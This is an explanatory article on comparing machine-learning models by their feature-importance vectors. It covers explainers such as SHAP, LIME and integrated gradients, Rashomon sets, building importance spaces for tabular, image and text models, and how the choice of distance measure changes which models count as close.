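# Comparing trained models by their feature-importance vectors: what the similarity measure captures and what it misses

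## Feature importance, and what it means for two models to behave alike

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output, such as an applicant's income and debts into a credit score, or the pixels of a photograph into a label. Feature-importance methods measure how much each input matters to the output, and they produce a list of numbers for each model, one per input. Researchers compare models that take the same inputs by comparing these lists, for example to detect stolen copies of a model. How useful the comparison is depends on what the numbers measure and what one means by two models being alike.

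Suppose a bank trains two models on its past loans to predict which borrowers will default. One is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The other is a boosted tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Each model is right about 80% of the loans held out from training. The bank can't tell from equal accuracy alone whether the models are interchangeable. If the 20% of loans that each gets wrong don't overlap, the models give opposite predictions for 40% of loans. Or they might agree on every loan but rely on different inputs, one mainly on income and the other on payment history.

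Credit models with almost equal accuracy are easy to produce. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports on 100 models of credit-card default that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The 95% interval for their accuracy ran from 79.25% to 79.77%.

### Features, explainers and importance vectors

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as income, a gene's expression level or a patch of an image. An explainer is a method that takes a model, and usually some inputs, and returns a score for each feature. The list of scores is an importance vector. (Other names are in use: in *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) it is the "model reliance vector".)

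*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports feature rankings for three models. In the logistic regression, the applicant's FICO credit score ranked first, followed by loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, and annual income. An XGBoost boosted tree ensemble had the same top two features, with the next two swapped. In the third model, loan amount ranked first. The models look similar by rank order, but the sizes of their scores can't be compared because they come from three explainers with different scales: the regression's own coefficients, a method called SHAP for the trees, and a built-in score for the third model.

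Scores can be local or global. Local scores explain one prediction, such as why an applicant got 65 points. Global scores summarise a feature's role over many inputs. The two can differ, because a feature that hardly matters for most applicants may decide the outcome for a few.

Scores can also be signed or unsigned. A signed score shows whether the feature pushed the output up or down, and an unsigned one gives only the size of the effect. The difference matters when local scores are averaged into global ones. If a feature adds 10 points for half the applicants and subtracts 10 for the other half, the average of the absolute values is 10 and the average of the signed values is 0, so the feature looks important under one convention and irrelevant under the other. Both conventions are in use. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) averages the absolute values. *Evaluating the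 Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) averages the signed values over 2,000 held-out rows. It also reports, for each feature, the share of rows whose score has the majority sign, which would reveal that the feature in the example pushes the output in opposite directions for different applicants.

### How the common explainers work

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model gets when one feature stops carrying information. To measure it for income, one shuffles the income column so that each applicant has somebody else's income, runs the model again, and records the rise in error. Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), tried this on a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. The forest predicted the party of 435 US congressmen from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one of the 16 votes tripled its error, and a forest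 with that vote alone did about as well as a forest with all 16. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the score as the model's loss with the feature scrambled divided by its loss on intact data. A value of 1 means no reliance on the feature, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. The method works on any model, but it needs the true outcomes because it measures the feature's contribution to accuracy. It can also mislead about redundant features. Breiman points out that if two features are identical, shuffling either one raises a forest's error by the same amount, although the second adds nothing once the forest has the first.

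Gini importance applies only to models made of decision trees. Each split in a tree is meant to separate the classes, and Gini impurity measures how mixed a group still is. It equals one minus the sum of the squared class shares, so a group of 100 borrowers of whom 50 defaulted has impurity 0.5. If a split on income produces two groups of 50, one with 10 defaulters and one with 40, each has impurity 0.32, and the drop of 0.18 is credited to income. A feature's score is the sum of these drops, weighted by group size, over all the splits that use it in every tree. The score is popular because it takes little extra computation once the forest exists, but Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) note in *The revival of the Gini importance?* that it favours features with many possible split points. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* explains that a feature with more cutpoints, such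 as income in dollars, has more chances to produce a good-looking split by luck than a yes-or-no feature such as home ownership.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. LIME makes many variants of the input by switching off parts of it, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It then runs the original model on each variant and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores, which are local and signed. In one of the paper's illustrations, a patient's sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

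Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. For a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps for image networks. These maps mark the pixels where a small change would move the class score most, and they tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that Grad-CAM instead averages the gradients for each channel of a late layer, weights the channels by these averages, and keeps the positive part of their sum, which gives a coarse heatmap.

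*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows a more basic problem with plain gradients, using a one-feature example. The output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though it produced the whole change. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so *x* gets a score of 1. The scores for all features always add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline.

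### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output. Write *F* for the set of all features and *v(S)* for the output one would expect when knowing only the features in the subset *S*. The score of feature *i* is

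$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* is revealed and the features in *S* are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average change in expected output from revealing feature *i*, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

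As an example, suppose a credit score depends on income and debt, and the average score is 50. For one applicant, we would expect a score of 60 if we knew only their income, 45 if we knew only their debt, and 65 if we knew both.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = 10 | 65 − 60 = 5 |
| Debt, then income | 65 − 45 = 20 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 15 | 0 |

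Income gets 15. Debt gets 0 because it raised the score by 5 points in one order and lowered it by 5 in the other, and the two changes cancelled. A model that ignored debt altogether could have the same two importance values for this applicant.

The scores sum to the prediction minus the average output, here 15 + 0 = 65 − 50. This holds for every input and every model, and Lundberg and Lee show that within their class of additive explanations, only the Shapley rule has this property together with two others. The more substantial of the two is consistency, which means that a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

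The formula doesn't specify what "knowing only the income" means. One reading averages the model's output over people who have that income. Another keeps the applicant's income and fills in the debt from background data, the reference inputs that stand in for absent features. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two readings agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, which income and debt are not. The formula can also take too long to compute exactly. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so outside special cases such as trees and linear models, software samples some of them. Sampling adds noise. In a loan-denial example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), the list of top features changed substantially when the researchers reran the same pipeline for the same applicant.

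| Explainer | Models | Scope | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | any | global | unsigned |
| Gini importance | trees only | global | unsigned |
| LIME | any | local | signed |
| Gradients, integrated gradients | differentiable | local | signed, though saliency maps usually drop the sign |
| SHAP | any | local, often averaged to global | signed |

No single explainer is the correct one. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller and so sets the output. The Shapley rule splits the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right. An importance vector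 therefore describes a model together with an explainer, and one can compare two vectors only if they come from the same explainer with the same settings.

### Three senses of behaving alike

If the bank's two models have close importance vectors, we hope they also behave alike. People mean at least three different things by "behave alike."

The narrowest sense of behaving alike is giving the same outputs on a given set of inputs. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, uses a strict version: two classifiers are prediction-equivalent on a dataset if they assign the same label to every row. A looser version measures the share of rows on which they agree. Both versions compare only labels, so two models may both label an applicant safe while one puts the chance of default at 5% and the other at 45%. Models with similar accuracy also agree less often than one might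 expect. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. Their average accuracies lay between 79.2% and 82.7%, but all five gave the same label for only 68.3% of test cases on average.

In a more demanding sense, two models behave alike if they give the same outputs on new or shifted inputs, such as next year's applicants or applicants in a recession. Agreement on one dataset is weak evidence for this. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks may agree on a test set only because its cases are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify their differences. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trains sets of models to perform similarly on familiar data and differently on shifted data. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that shows how such differences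 can arise accidentally. It separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were about atheism. A classifier that had learned the actual vocabulary of the two subjects could match it closely on this dataset but would differ from it on text without those words.

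Finally, two models can behave alike by responding in the same way when somebody changes an input. For example, if both models reject an applicant and she then pays off half her debt, they respond alike if both now accept her or both still reject her. This matters in practice for recourse, which concerns what a person would have to change to get a different decision. Thackshanaramana notes that the answer depends on which model the institution deployed, even among models that classify her identically today.

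A feature's importance score can differ from the effect of changing that feature. The worked example shows this when absent features take their values from background data. Swapping the applicant's income for other people's incomes, while keeping her debt, lowers the model's score from 65 to 45 on average. That is a fall of 20, but the SHAP score of income is 15. Swapping her debt lowers the model's score by 5, but the SHAP score of debt is 0. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution, which divides up one prediction relative to a reference, from the effect of intervening on a feature. They call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation.

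If two models give the same output on every possible input, they behave alike in all three senses, agreeing on given data, on shifted data and under any change. Integrated gradients then give them identical importance vectors, and so does exact SHAP with the same background data, because both methods depend only on the model's outputs. Gini importance may still differ, because it depends on how the trees were built. Real comparisons cover only some inputs, so two models can be alike in one sense but not in another.

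Some writers go further and count explanations as behaviour. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) includes in its definition any behavioural difference between equally good models that has real-world consequences, and lists conflicting feature-importance scores as an example. That definition makes it partly circular to ask whether importance scores track behaviour, so it is better to define behaviour as the model's outputs alone.

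### Other ways to compare models

The most direct way to compare two models is to run them on the same inputs and count how often their outputs agree, or measure the gap between their predicted probabilities. This requires no access to either model's internals, and the result has the same meaning for any type of model. But it depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

Comparing weights avoids that. Two networks of the same design with nearly the same weights will have nearly the same outputs on every input. But networks with the same outputs can have different weights, because reordering the neurons in a layer rearranges the weights without changing the outputs. A logistic regression and a tree ensemble also have no matching weights to compare. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) removes some of these limits for language models with a distance that ignores reorderings and works across different sizes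 and vocabularies. However, this distance measures ancestry. Two training runs of the small open model Pythia-410M, on nearly the same text, began at distance 0 and ended at 1.55, just short of the right angle (1.57) expected for unrelated models.

A third approach compares internal representations, the activations inside two networks as they process the same inputs. Researchers must first decide which differences count, such as whether to treat a pattern of activations and a rotated copy of it as the same. Klabunde and colleagues warn that networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, and that a high similarity score for representations doesn't guarantee similar outputs.

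Importance vectors are appealing because they avoid several of these obstacles at once. Each position in the vector refers to the same feature for every model, so models with different architectures can be compared. *A Zest of LIME* makes this case explicitly. It fits LIME to both models at the same reference points, concatenates the resulting weights into one long vector per model, and measures the angle between the vectors. The comparison still depends on inputs, because someone has to choose the reference points.

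Importance vectors are also attractive because a person can read them. A disagreement rate of 8% between two credit models doesn't show how they differ, while a pair of importance vectors may show that only one relies on postcode. Ribeiro and colleagues compare two text classifiers this way. The words highlighted as important made it obvious that the classifier with the higher validation accuracy was the worse model.

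### The Rashomon set

The situation the bank is in, with several equally good models and no obvious way to choose, has a name. A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error on a task lies within a stated tolerance of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \,\}$$

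where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, *L* is the loss, *Z* is the data, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a benchmark, usually the best model available, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best credit model errs on 20% of applicants and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model in the class that errs on at most 21% belongs. Widening the class or the tolerance changes the membership, and so does a different dataset or loss. For most kinds of model nobody can list the whole set, so researchers work with a sample of it. Poiret and colleagues, for example, tried 17 kinds of model on each dataset and kept the three configurations that scored best.

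Membership in a Rashomon set limits only a model's error, so two members can give the same applicant opposite answers. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that if one model refuses someone a loan that an equally accurate model would approve, that person may have grounds to question the decision. The size of the set is a poor guide to how often its members disagree. In the experiments in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), varying a network's random starting weights produced smaller Rashomon sets whose members disagreed more.

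One good model in the set may depend on a feature that another hardly uses, so Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a range for each feature, from the lowest to the highest reliance of any model in the set.

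## Turning each model into a point in a common space

Fisher and colleagues' ranges describe one feature at a time. To compare whole models, one treats all of a model's importance scores as the coordinates of a point. A credit model with importance scores of 15 for income and 0 for debt becomes the point (15, 0), and any other model explained in the same way becomes a point in the same plane. This common space, called an importance space, has 1,000 dimensions when there are 1,000 features, but distances between points work as they do in a plane.

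### The procedure

Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, placed 10,000 models in such a space. All were logistic regressions that distinguish tumour samples from normal tissue by the activity of genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 different ways, and for each split trained 100 models that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. The construction has seven steps, which are much the same in other studies:

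1. Fix the features. Bensmail kept the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most, and rescaled each gene once for all models.
2. Choose the probe set, the inputs on which every model will be explained. Here it was 200 held-out patients for each split.
3. Choose the explainer and its background data. Bensmail used SHAP, and separately LIME, with the same settings and background for every model.
4. Choose the output to explain. For SHAP it was the log-odds of a tumour, a rescaled form of the probability.
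5. Compute the scores. This gives 200 × 1,000 numbers per model.
6. Combine them. Bensmail averaged over the patients, which left 1,000 numbers per model.
7. Normalise. Bensmail divided each vector by its length, so that every vector had length 1.

Each of these choices can move the points. Suppose the bank's data has one column for home ownership, and a model gives it a score of 3. If the data used three yes-or-no columns (own, rent, other), that score might split into three scores of 1. The straight-line distance from a model that ignores home ownership would then fall from 3 to √3 (about 1.7), even though neither model's outputs had changed.

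The probe set determines which part of a model's behaviour the map covers. Bensmail chose patients to whom a separate random forest gave a probability between 45% and 55%. Such patients are unusual, since the 10,000 models were right about 98% of the time on average. Two models could have similar importance vectors for these patients but less similar ones for clear cases. The mix of outcomes in the probe set matters too. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) used clinical data in which 8.8% of cases had the outcome of interest. Rebalancing both the probe inputs and the background data to 50% changed the global SHAP ranking, and networks built from the top-ranked variables of the balanced version generally performed better.

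The background data are usually a random sample, which adds noise to the SHAP scores. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one network to predict deaths in intensive care and computed its SHAP scores 100 times at each sample size, with a new random background each time. Going from 100 to 1,000 background patients cut the variance of the scores for age by about 93%. The order of the features still varied at 1,000, mostly among those of middling importance. The same model can therefore be mapped to many different points. Using the same background rows for every model doesn't remove this error, but it stops the error from separating two identical models.

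One shortcut is to replace the background sample with a few cluster centres that summarise the data, which makes repeated runs agree much better. However, on a loan dataset, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that scores computed this way were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background scores as those from a random sample. The paper points out that a different background defines different Shapley values, so the cluster centres may give stable estimates of a different quantity than the full background does.

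### Which output to explain

A credit model that predicts a probability of repayment *p* has at least three outputs that one could explain: *p* itself, the log-odds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the decision to accept or reject. Kumar and Chandran (2021) show in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that these outputs can have different importance vectors, even though the log-odds rise whenever *p* does and the decision depends only on whether *p* is above a threshold.

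In an example adapted from theirs, the log-odds are the sum of two independent, normally distributed features that both average zero. The first varies widely among applicants (a standard deviation of 2), and the second hardly varies (0.05). The bank accepts anyone whose log-odds are at least zero, and one applicant has a value of 0.1 on both features. If we explain the log-odds, each feature gets a Shapley score of 0.1. If we explain the decision, Kumar and Chandran's formula gives 0.48 to the first feature and 0.02 to the second. Knowing only the applicant's first value makes acceptance almost certain, because the second feature is rarely below −0.1, while knowing only the second value leaves the chance of acceptance close to 50%. The same model and applicant can therefore be represented by the point (0.1, 0.1) or (0.48, 0.02), depending on which output we explain.

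Global scores also differ between log-odds and probability outputs. In one of Kumar and Chandran's simulations, one feature was 5 times as important as the other for log-odds and 6.4 times as important for probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a model whose features rank differently under the two outputs.

Measuring importance in probability also shrinks the scores for confident predictions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of two redundant cues that both support a prediction. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds sharply, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%. If one averages probability scores over a probe set, the result may therefore mostly reflect the inputs on which the model is uncertain.

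Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the institution uses, such as the decision for loan approvals. For a map of many models, using the same output for every score matters at least as much. In Bensmail's study, the LIME scores explain probabilities and the SHAP scores explain log-odds, so the study never compares LIME values with SHAP values.

Models trained for different tasks may have no output in common. When Song, Chen and colleagues built a model space for image networks in *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (2019), they explained a hidden layer instead of the output. They computed an importance map for each unit in the layer and averaged the maps.

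### One global vector or many local ones

With *N* probe inputs and *d* features, an explainer that gives local scores produces *N* × *d* numbers per model. Averaging over the inputs, as Bensmail did, leaves one global vector of *d* numbers. Joining the *N* local vectors end to end instead, as the Zest distance does with LIME weights, keeps all *N* × *d* numbers. The table compares three made-up credit models on three applicants. Each cell gives the income score, then the debt score.

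| Model | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6, −3 | −6, −3 | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | 4, 3 |
| B | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | 0, 3 |
| C | −6, +3 | +6, +3 | 0, +3 | 0, +3 | 4, 3 |

Signed averaging puts A and B at the same point, although income has large effects in A and none in B. Averaging absolute values separates A from B but puts A and C at the same point, although they push every applicant in opposite directions. The joined vectors, such as (6, −3, −6, −3, 0, −3) for A, differ for all three models.

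Signed averages of SHAP scores have a further problem that is easy to overlook. When the explained output is the log-odds of a logistic regression, Kumar and Chandran give the score of feature *i* as

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\mu_i$ is the average value in the background data. Averaging over the probe set gives $\beta_i$ times the gap between the probe set's average and the background's average. If the probe applicants are typical, this gap is close to zero, and so is the average score, however large the coefficient. A signed global vector therefore depends on how the probe set differs from the background as well as on the model. This applies to Bensmail's SHAP vectors. All the models from one split share the same patients, so comparing them is still fair, but a different choice of patients would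 give the genes different weights.

Joined vectors keep more information about outputs than global vectors do. Unlike identical global vectors, identical joined SHAP vectors guarantee that two models' outputs on the probe inputs differ only by a constant, because exact SHAP scores sum to the prediction minus the average output.

Joined vectors have other drawbacks. Bensmail's vectors would have had 200,000 numbers per model instead of 1,000, and nobody could read them as a ranking of genes. Joined vectors are also noisier than averaged ones, because averaging partly cancels random errors in the local scores. They also need the same inputs in the same order for every model, since each coordinate stands for one feature of one input.

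If global vectors are computed on different inputs for different models, the distance between two points reflects differences in the inputs as well as in the models. Bensmail had this problem when refitting a published biomarker model on 20 resamples of its patients, because each refit had its own test patients. Bensmail therefore compared pairs of refits on patients that both had held out, and the refits still disagreed, which showed that the models themselves differed.

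### Normalising, and when vectors are comparable

Dividing a vector by its length keeps the proportions between features and discards the overall size. A model with scores (15, 5) and one with scores (3, 1) then become the same point, although the first model's scores are five times as large. This is useful if the two models merely express their outputs on different scales, but it removes the information needed to compare the size of their effects.

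A joined vector can be rescaled separately for each input or as a whole. Song and colleagues use only the direction of each image's map, so every image counts equally. Rescaling the whole vector instead gives more weight to inputs with large scores.

Two vectors are comparable only if they use the same explainer and settings, and they must also cover the same features on the same scale and explain the same output. Joined vectors must also use the same probe inputs. A difference in scale is easy to miss with gradients. If one model takes income in dollars and another takes it in thousands of dollars, the second model's gradient for income is 1,000 times as large even if the two models always give the same output. SHAP doesn't have this problem because it swaps whole values instead of measuring a slope.

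Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions. It covers these choices and others, such as the number of samples, the random seeds, and whether the scores are signed, absolute or clipped. One item is the baseline, and they cite work in which changing it from zero to the average input reversed the sign of most features' integrated gradients scores for the same model and input.

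One can investigate a disagreement between two explainers, or between two models, by first checking that the explained output and the features match, then checking that the background or baseline matches, and finally measuring the sampling error against a longer run. The difference is worth interpreting only if it remains after these checks.

### Images

The bank's two models take the same columns, so their features line up automatically. Image networks often take inputs of different sizes, so their maps have different numbers of pixels. Song and colleagues gave each network resized copies of the same photographs, then resized the maps to the photographs' original dimensions. Each coordinate then refers to the same place in the same photograph for every network. But resizing can blur a map, so fine differences between networks may disappear.

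Pixels are awkward features even when the maps line up, because the same pixel may show a petal in one photograph and sky in the next, whereas income means the same thing for every applicant. Averaging maps over many photographs shows where the important pixels tend to be, but not what they depict.

Some researchers score segments instead of pixels. They cut each photograph into patches, use the same patches for every model, and give each patch one score. This makes the vectors shorter and less sensitive to small shifts, but the top-left patch of one photograph still doesn't correspond to the top-left patch of another.

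Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, get around this by grouping patches according to what they show. IMACS compares two image classifiers as follows:

1. It samples 100 photographs for each model, with equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives.
2. It cuts each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid. A fast gradient-based method picks the five patches that are likely to matter most.
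3. It computes Shapley values for those patches, using blurring to stand in for a patch's absence. This gives 500 scored patches per model.
4. A third network, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, converts each patch into a list of numbers. Patches that look alike get similar lists.
5. A clustering algorithm sorts the patches from both models into groups, and IMACS compares the two models' scores within each group.

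The groups act as the shared features. A group of petals or rooftops means the same thing for both models, wherever the petals or rooftops appear. The third network is necessary because the two classifiers represent the same patch differently internally.

Schoop and colleagues tested IMACS on two networks that they had deliberately made different. They trained both to recognise five kinds of flower, but for one they stamped a watermark on half of the sunflower photographs. The normal network was 94.9% accurate on its test set, and the watermark-trained network was 91.8% accurate on its own test set. When they put watermarks on half of the test photographs of every flower, the normal network was 95.1% accurate and the other only 79.6%. One of the groups that IMACS produced consisted almost entirely of watermarks. For the sunflower class, the watermark-trained network had its highest average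 score in this group, while the normal network's average was near zero.

They also compared a trained network with an untrained one, whose average scores were close to zero in every group. Rescaling the scores to unit length would have removed this difference in magnitude.

Another test used two networks that classify land use from satellite images, one trained on European cities and one on the United States. Each was more than 93% accurate on its own test set, but the European network was only 38.7% accurate on the American images. IMACS suggested a reason for the errors in the residential class. The European network gave high scores to greenery, almost always in images that it wrongly labelled residential. The American network gave high scores to a wider range of patterns, including angled roofs, small buildings and residential streets. This explanation is plausible, but Schoop and colleagues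 didn't test it, for example by removing the greenery and seeing whether the predictions changed. The watermark test is better evidence, because they knew the right answer in advance.

IMACS also breaks the rule that both models should get the same probe inputs. Each model has its own sample of photographs and its own top five patches, so a group may contain many more patches from one model than from the other. Part of the difference between the two averages may then come from the sampling. Schoop and colleagues treat such an imbalance as a possible clue to how the models differ. They also acknowledge that the method discards a patch's position and surroundings, which can make it hard to see what a group represents.

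### Text

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. The program that splits the text, called a tokeniser, differs between models. One might split "defaulted" into "default" and "ed", and another into "def", "ault" and "ed". The same sentence can then give importance vectors of different lengths, and the tenth score in one vector may be for a different piece of text from the tenth score in the other.

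Few researchers have compared language models by token attributions, even in 2025 and 2026. The main example is *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which places 239 open-weight models, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, in one space. *ABLE* uses a probe set of 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks, and explains the log-probability of each answer option, right or wrong. The explainer gives each token one score per option by multiplying the numbers that represent the token by their gradients and adding up the products.

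To make scores comparable across tokenisers, Wang and colleagues divide each token's score equally among its characters, then add up the character scores in each word. If the tokens "default" and "ed" score 0.7 and 0.2, each letter gets 0.1 and the word "defaulted" gets 0.9. A question of 50 words with four options therefore gives 200 word scores for any model. Joining the scores for all 1,200 questions gives a vector of roughly 100,000 numbers.

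Wang and colleagues then multiply this vector by a random matrix to shrink it to 256 numbers. A random projection like this roughly preserves the distances between points, with a typical error of about 4% at this size. They chose 256 because larger vectors did little to improve predictions of which models were related. Rescaling each vector to unit length before the projection generally improved those predictions.

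The map depends partly on which questions are used. When Wang and colleagues split the questions into two random halves and built a map from each, the distances between models in the two maps had a correlation of 0.72, which they consider strong. This suggests that the broad layout is stable, but the distances in one map explain only about half of the variation in the other. A map built from all the questions should be more reliable than either, but small differences in distance still deserve little trust.

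The alignment may also give part of a word's score to the wrong word. Some tokenisers attach the space before a word to that word's token, but ABLE assigns spaces to the preceding word. If the space counts as one of the token's characters, the preceding word gets the space's share of the score. For a one-letter word such as "a", that share would be half. Wang and colleagues also note that splitting at spaces may not suit computer code or languages written without spaces.

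*Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) aligns tokenisers differently, though it does so to compare attention-layer outputs, not importance scores. It cuts the text only where every model has a token boundary. Each segment then consists of whole tokens, so one could add up their importance scores without dividing any of them. But adding a model with longer tokens may merge some segments, which changes the features for all the other models.

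Deleting whole words avoids the problem, because the words are the features from the start. Wang and colleagues tried this on eight models from the Llama 2 family, measuring how much the log-probability of each answer changed when they deleted words from the question. This requires the answer probabilities and many extra runs of the model, but not access to its weights.

Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different text on different runs, and the right unit of explanation might be a token, a sentence or a whole document. Attribution is easier for multiple-choice questions, because each option has a single log-probability to explain.

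## How the choice of distance decides which models are close

Comparing models as points in importance space requires choosing how to measure the distance between them. Common measures can give different answers about which of two models is closer to a third. The five credit models below, each with signed importance scores for three features, show this.

| Model | Income | Debt | Account age | Compared with A |
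|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | every score is half the size |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | same order, but nearly equal scores |
| D | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | debt has the opposite sign |
| E | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | income and debt change places |

### Measures that use the scores themselves

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

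A and B differ by 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the Euclidean distance between them is √0.115, or about 0.34. The distances from A to the other models are 0.31 for C, 0.42 for E and 0.60 for D. C is nearer to A than B is, even though B has exactly A's proportions and C barely distinguishes between the features. As with normalising, whether this is a mistake depends on whether B's smaller scores reflect weaker effects or only a different output scale.

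Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences instead of squaring them, and it also puts C (0.48) slightly nearer to A than B is (0.50). *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) compares models that predict the survival of prostate cancer patients by averaging the Manhattan distance between two models' SHAP vectors over the test patients. As a sensible precaution, the paper also reports two direct measures of behaviour: how far apart the predicted probabilities are and how often the models rank patients differently.

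Cosine similarity removes overall size from the comparison. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus this value. B now has a similarity of 1 to A, followed by C at 0.89, E at 0.80 and D at 0.61. Bensmail chose cosine distance for the map of 10,000 tumour classifiers because it compares the direction of the vectors and leaves out their magnitude.

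Choosing between Euclidean and cosine distance amounts to choosing whether to normalise the vectors first. If every vector has length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, as Bensmail and *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) both point out, so the two measures always agree on which of two models is closer to a third. When the five vectors are rescaled to length 1, the Euclidean distance from A is 0 for B and 0.48 for C.

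Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after one subtracts from each vector the average of its own scores:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation ignores overall size and any constant added to all the scores. This makes C look more like A, with a correlation of 0.95. C's scores differ from their average by only about 0.03, 0.01 and −0.03, but Pearson correlation magnifies these differences, which have roughly the same pattern as A's large ones. E's correlation with A is only 0.29, although their cosine similarity is 0.80.

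### Rankings, top features and signs

Other measures discard the scores and keep only their order. Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of feature *i* in the two models and *d* is the number of features. Kendall correlation looks at every pair of features and asks whether both models put the pair in the same order:

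$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Software usually corrects τ for ties. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a new explainer, converts the corrected value to the distance (1 − τ)/2, which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones.

If we rank features by the absolute size of their scores, B, C and D have the same ranking as A, so their Spearman and Kendall correlations with A are both 1. Only E differs, with correlations of 0.5 and 0.33. Ranking the signed values separates D from A, because debt drops to last place. But D's Spearman correlation is then 0.5, the same as E's, so reversing a sign lowers the correlation as much as swapping two features.

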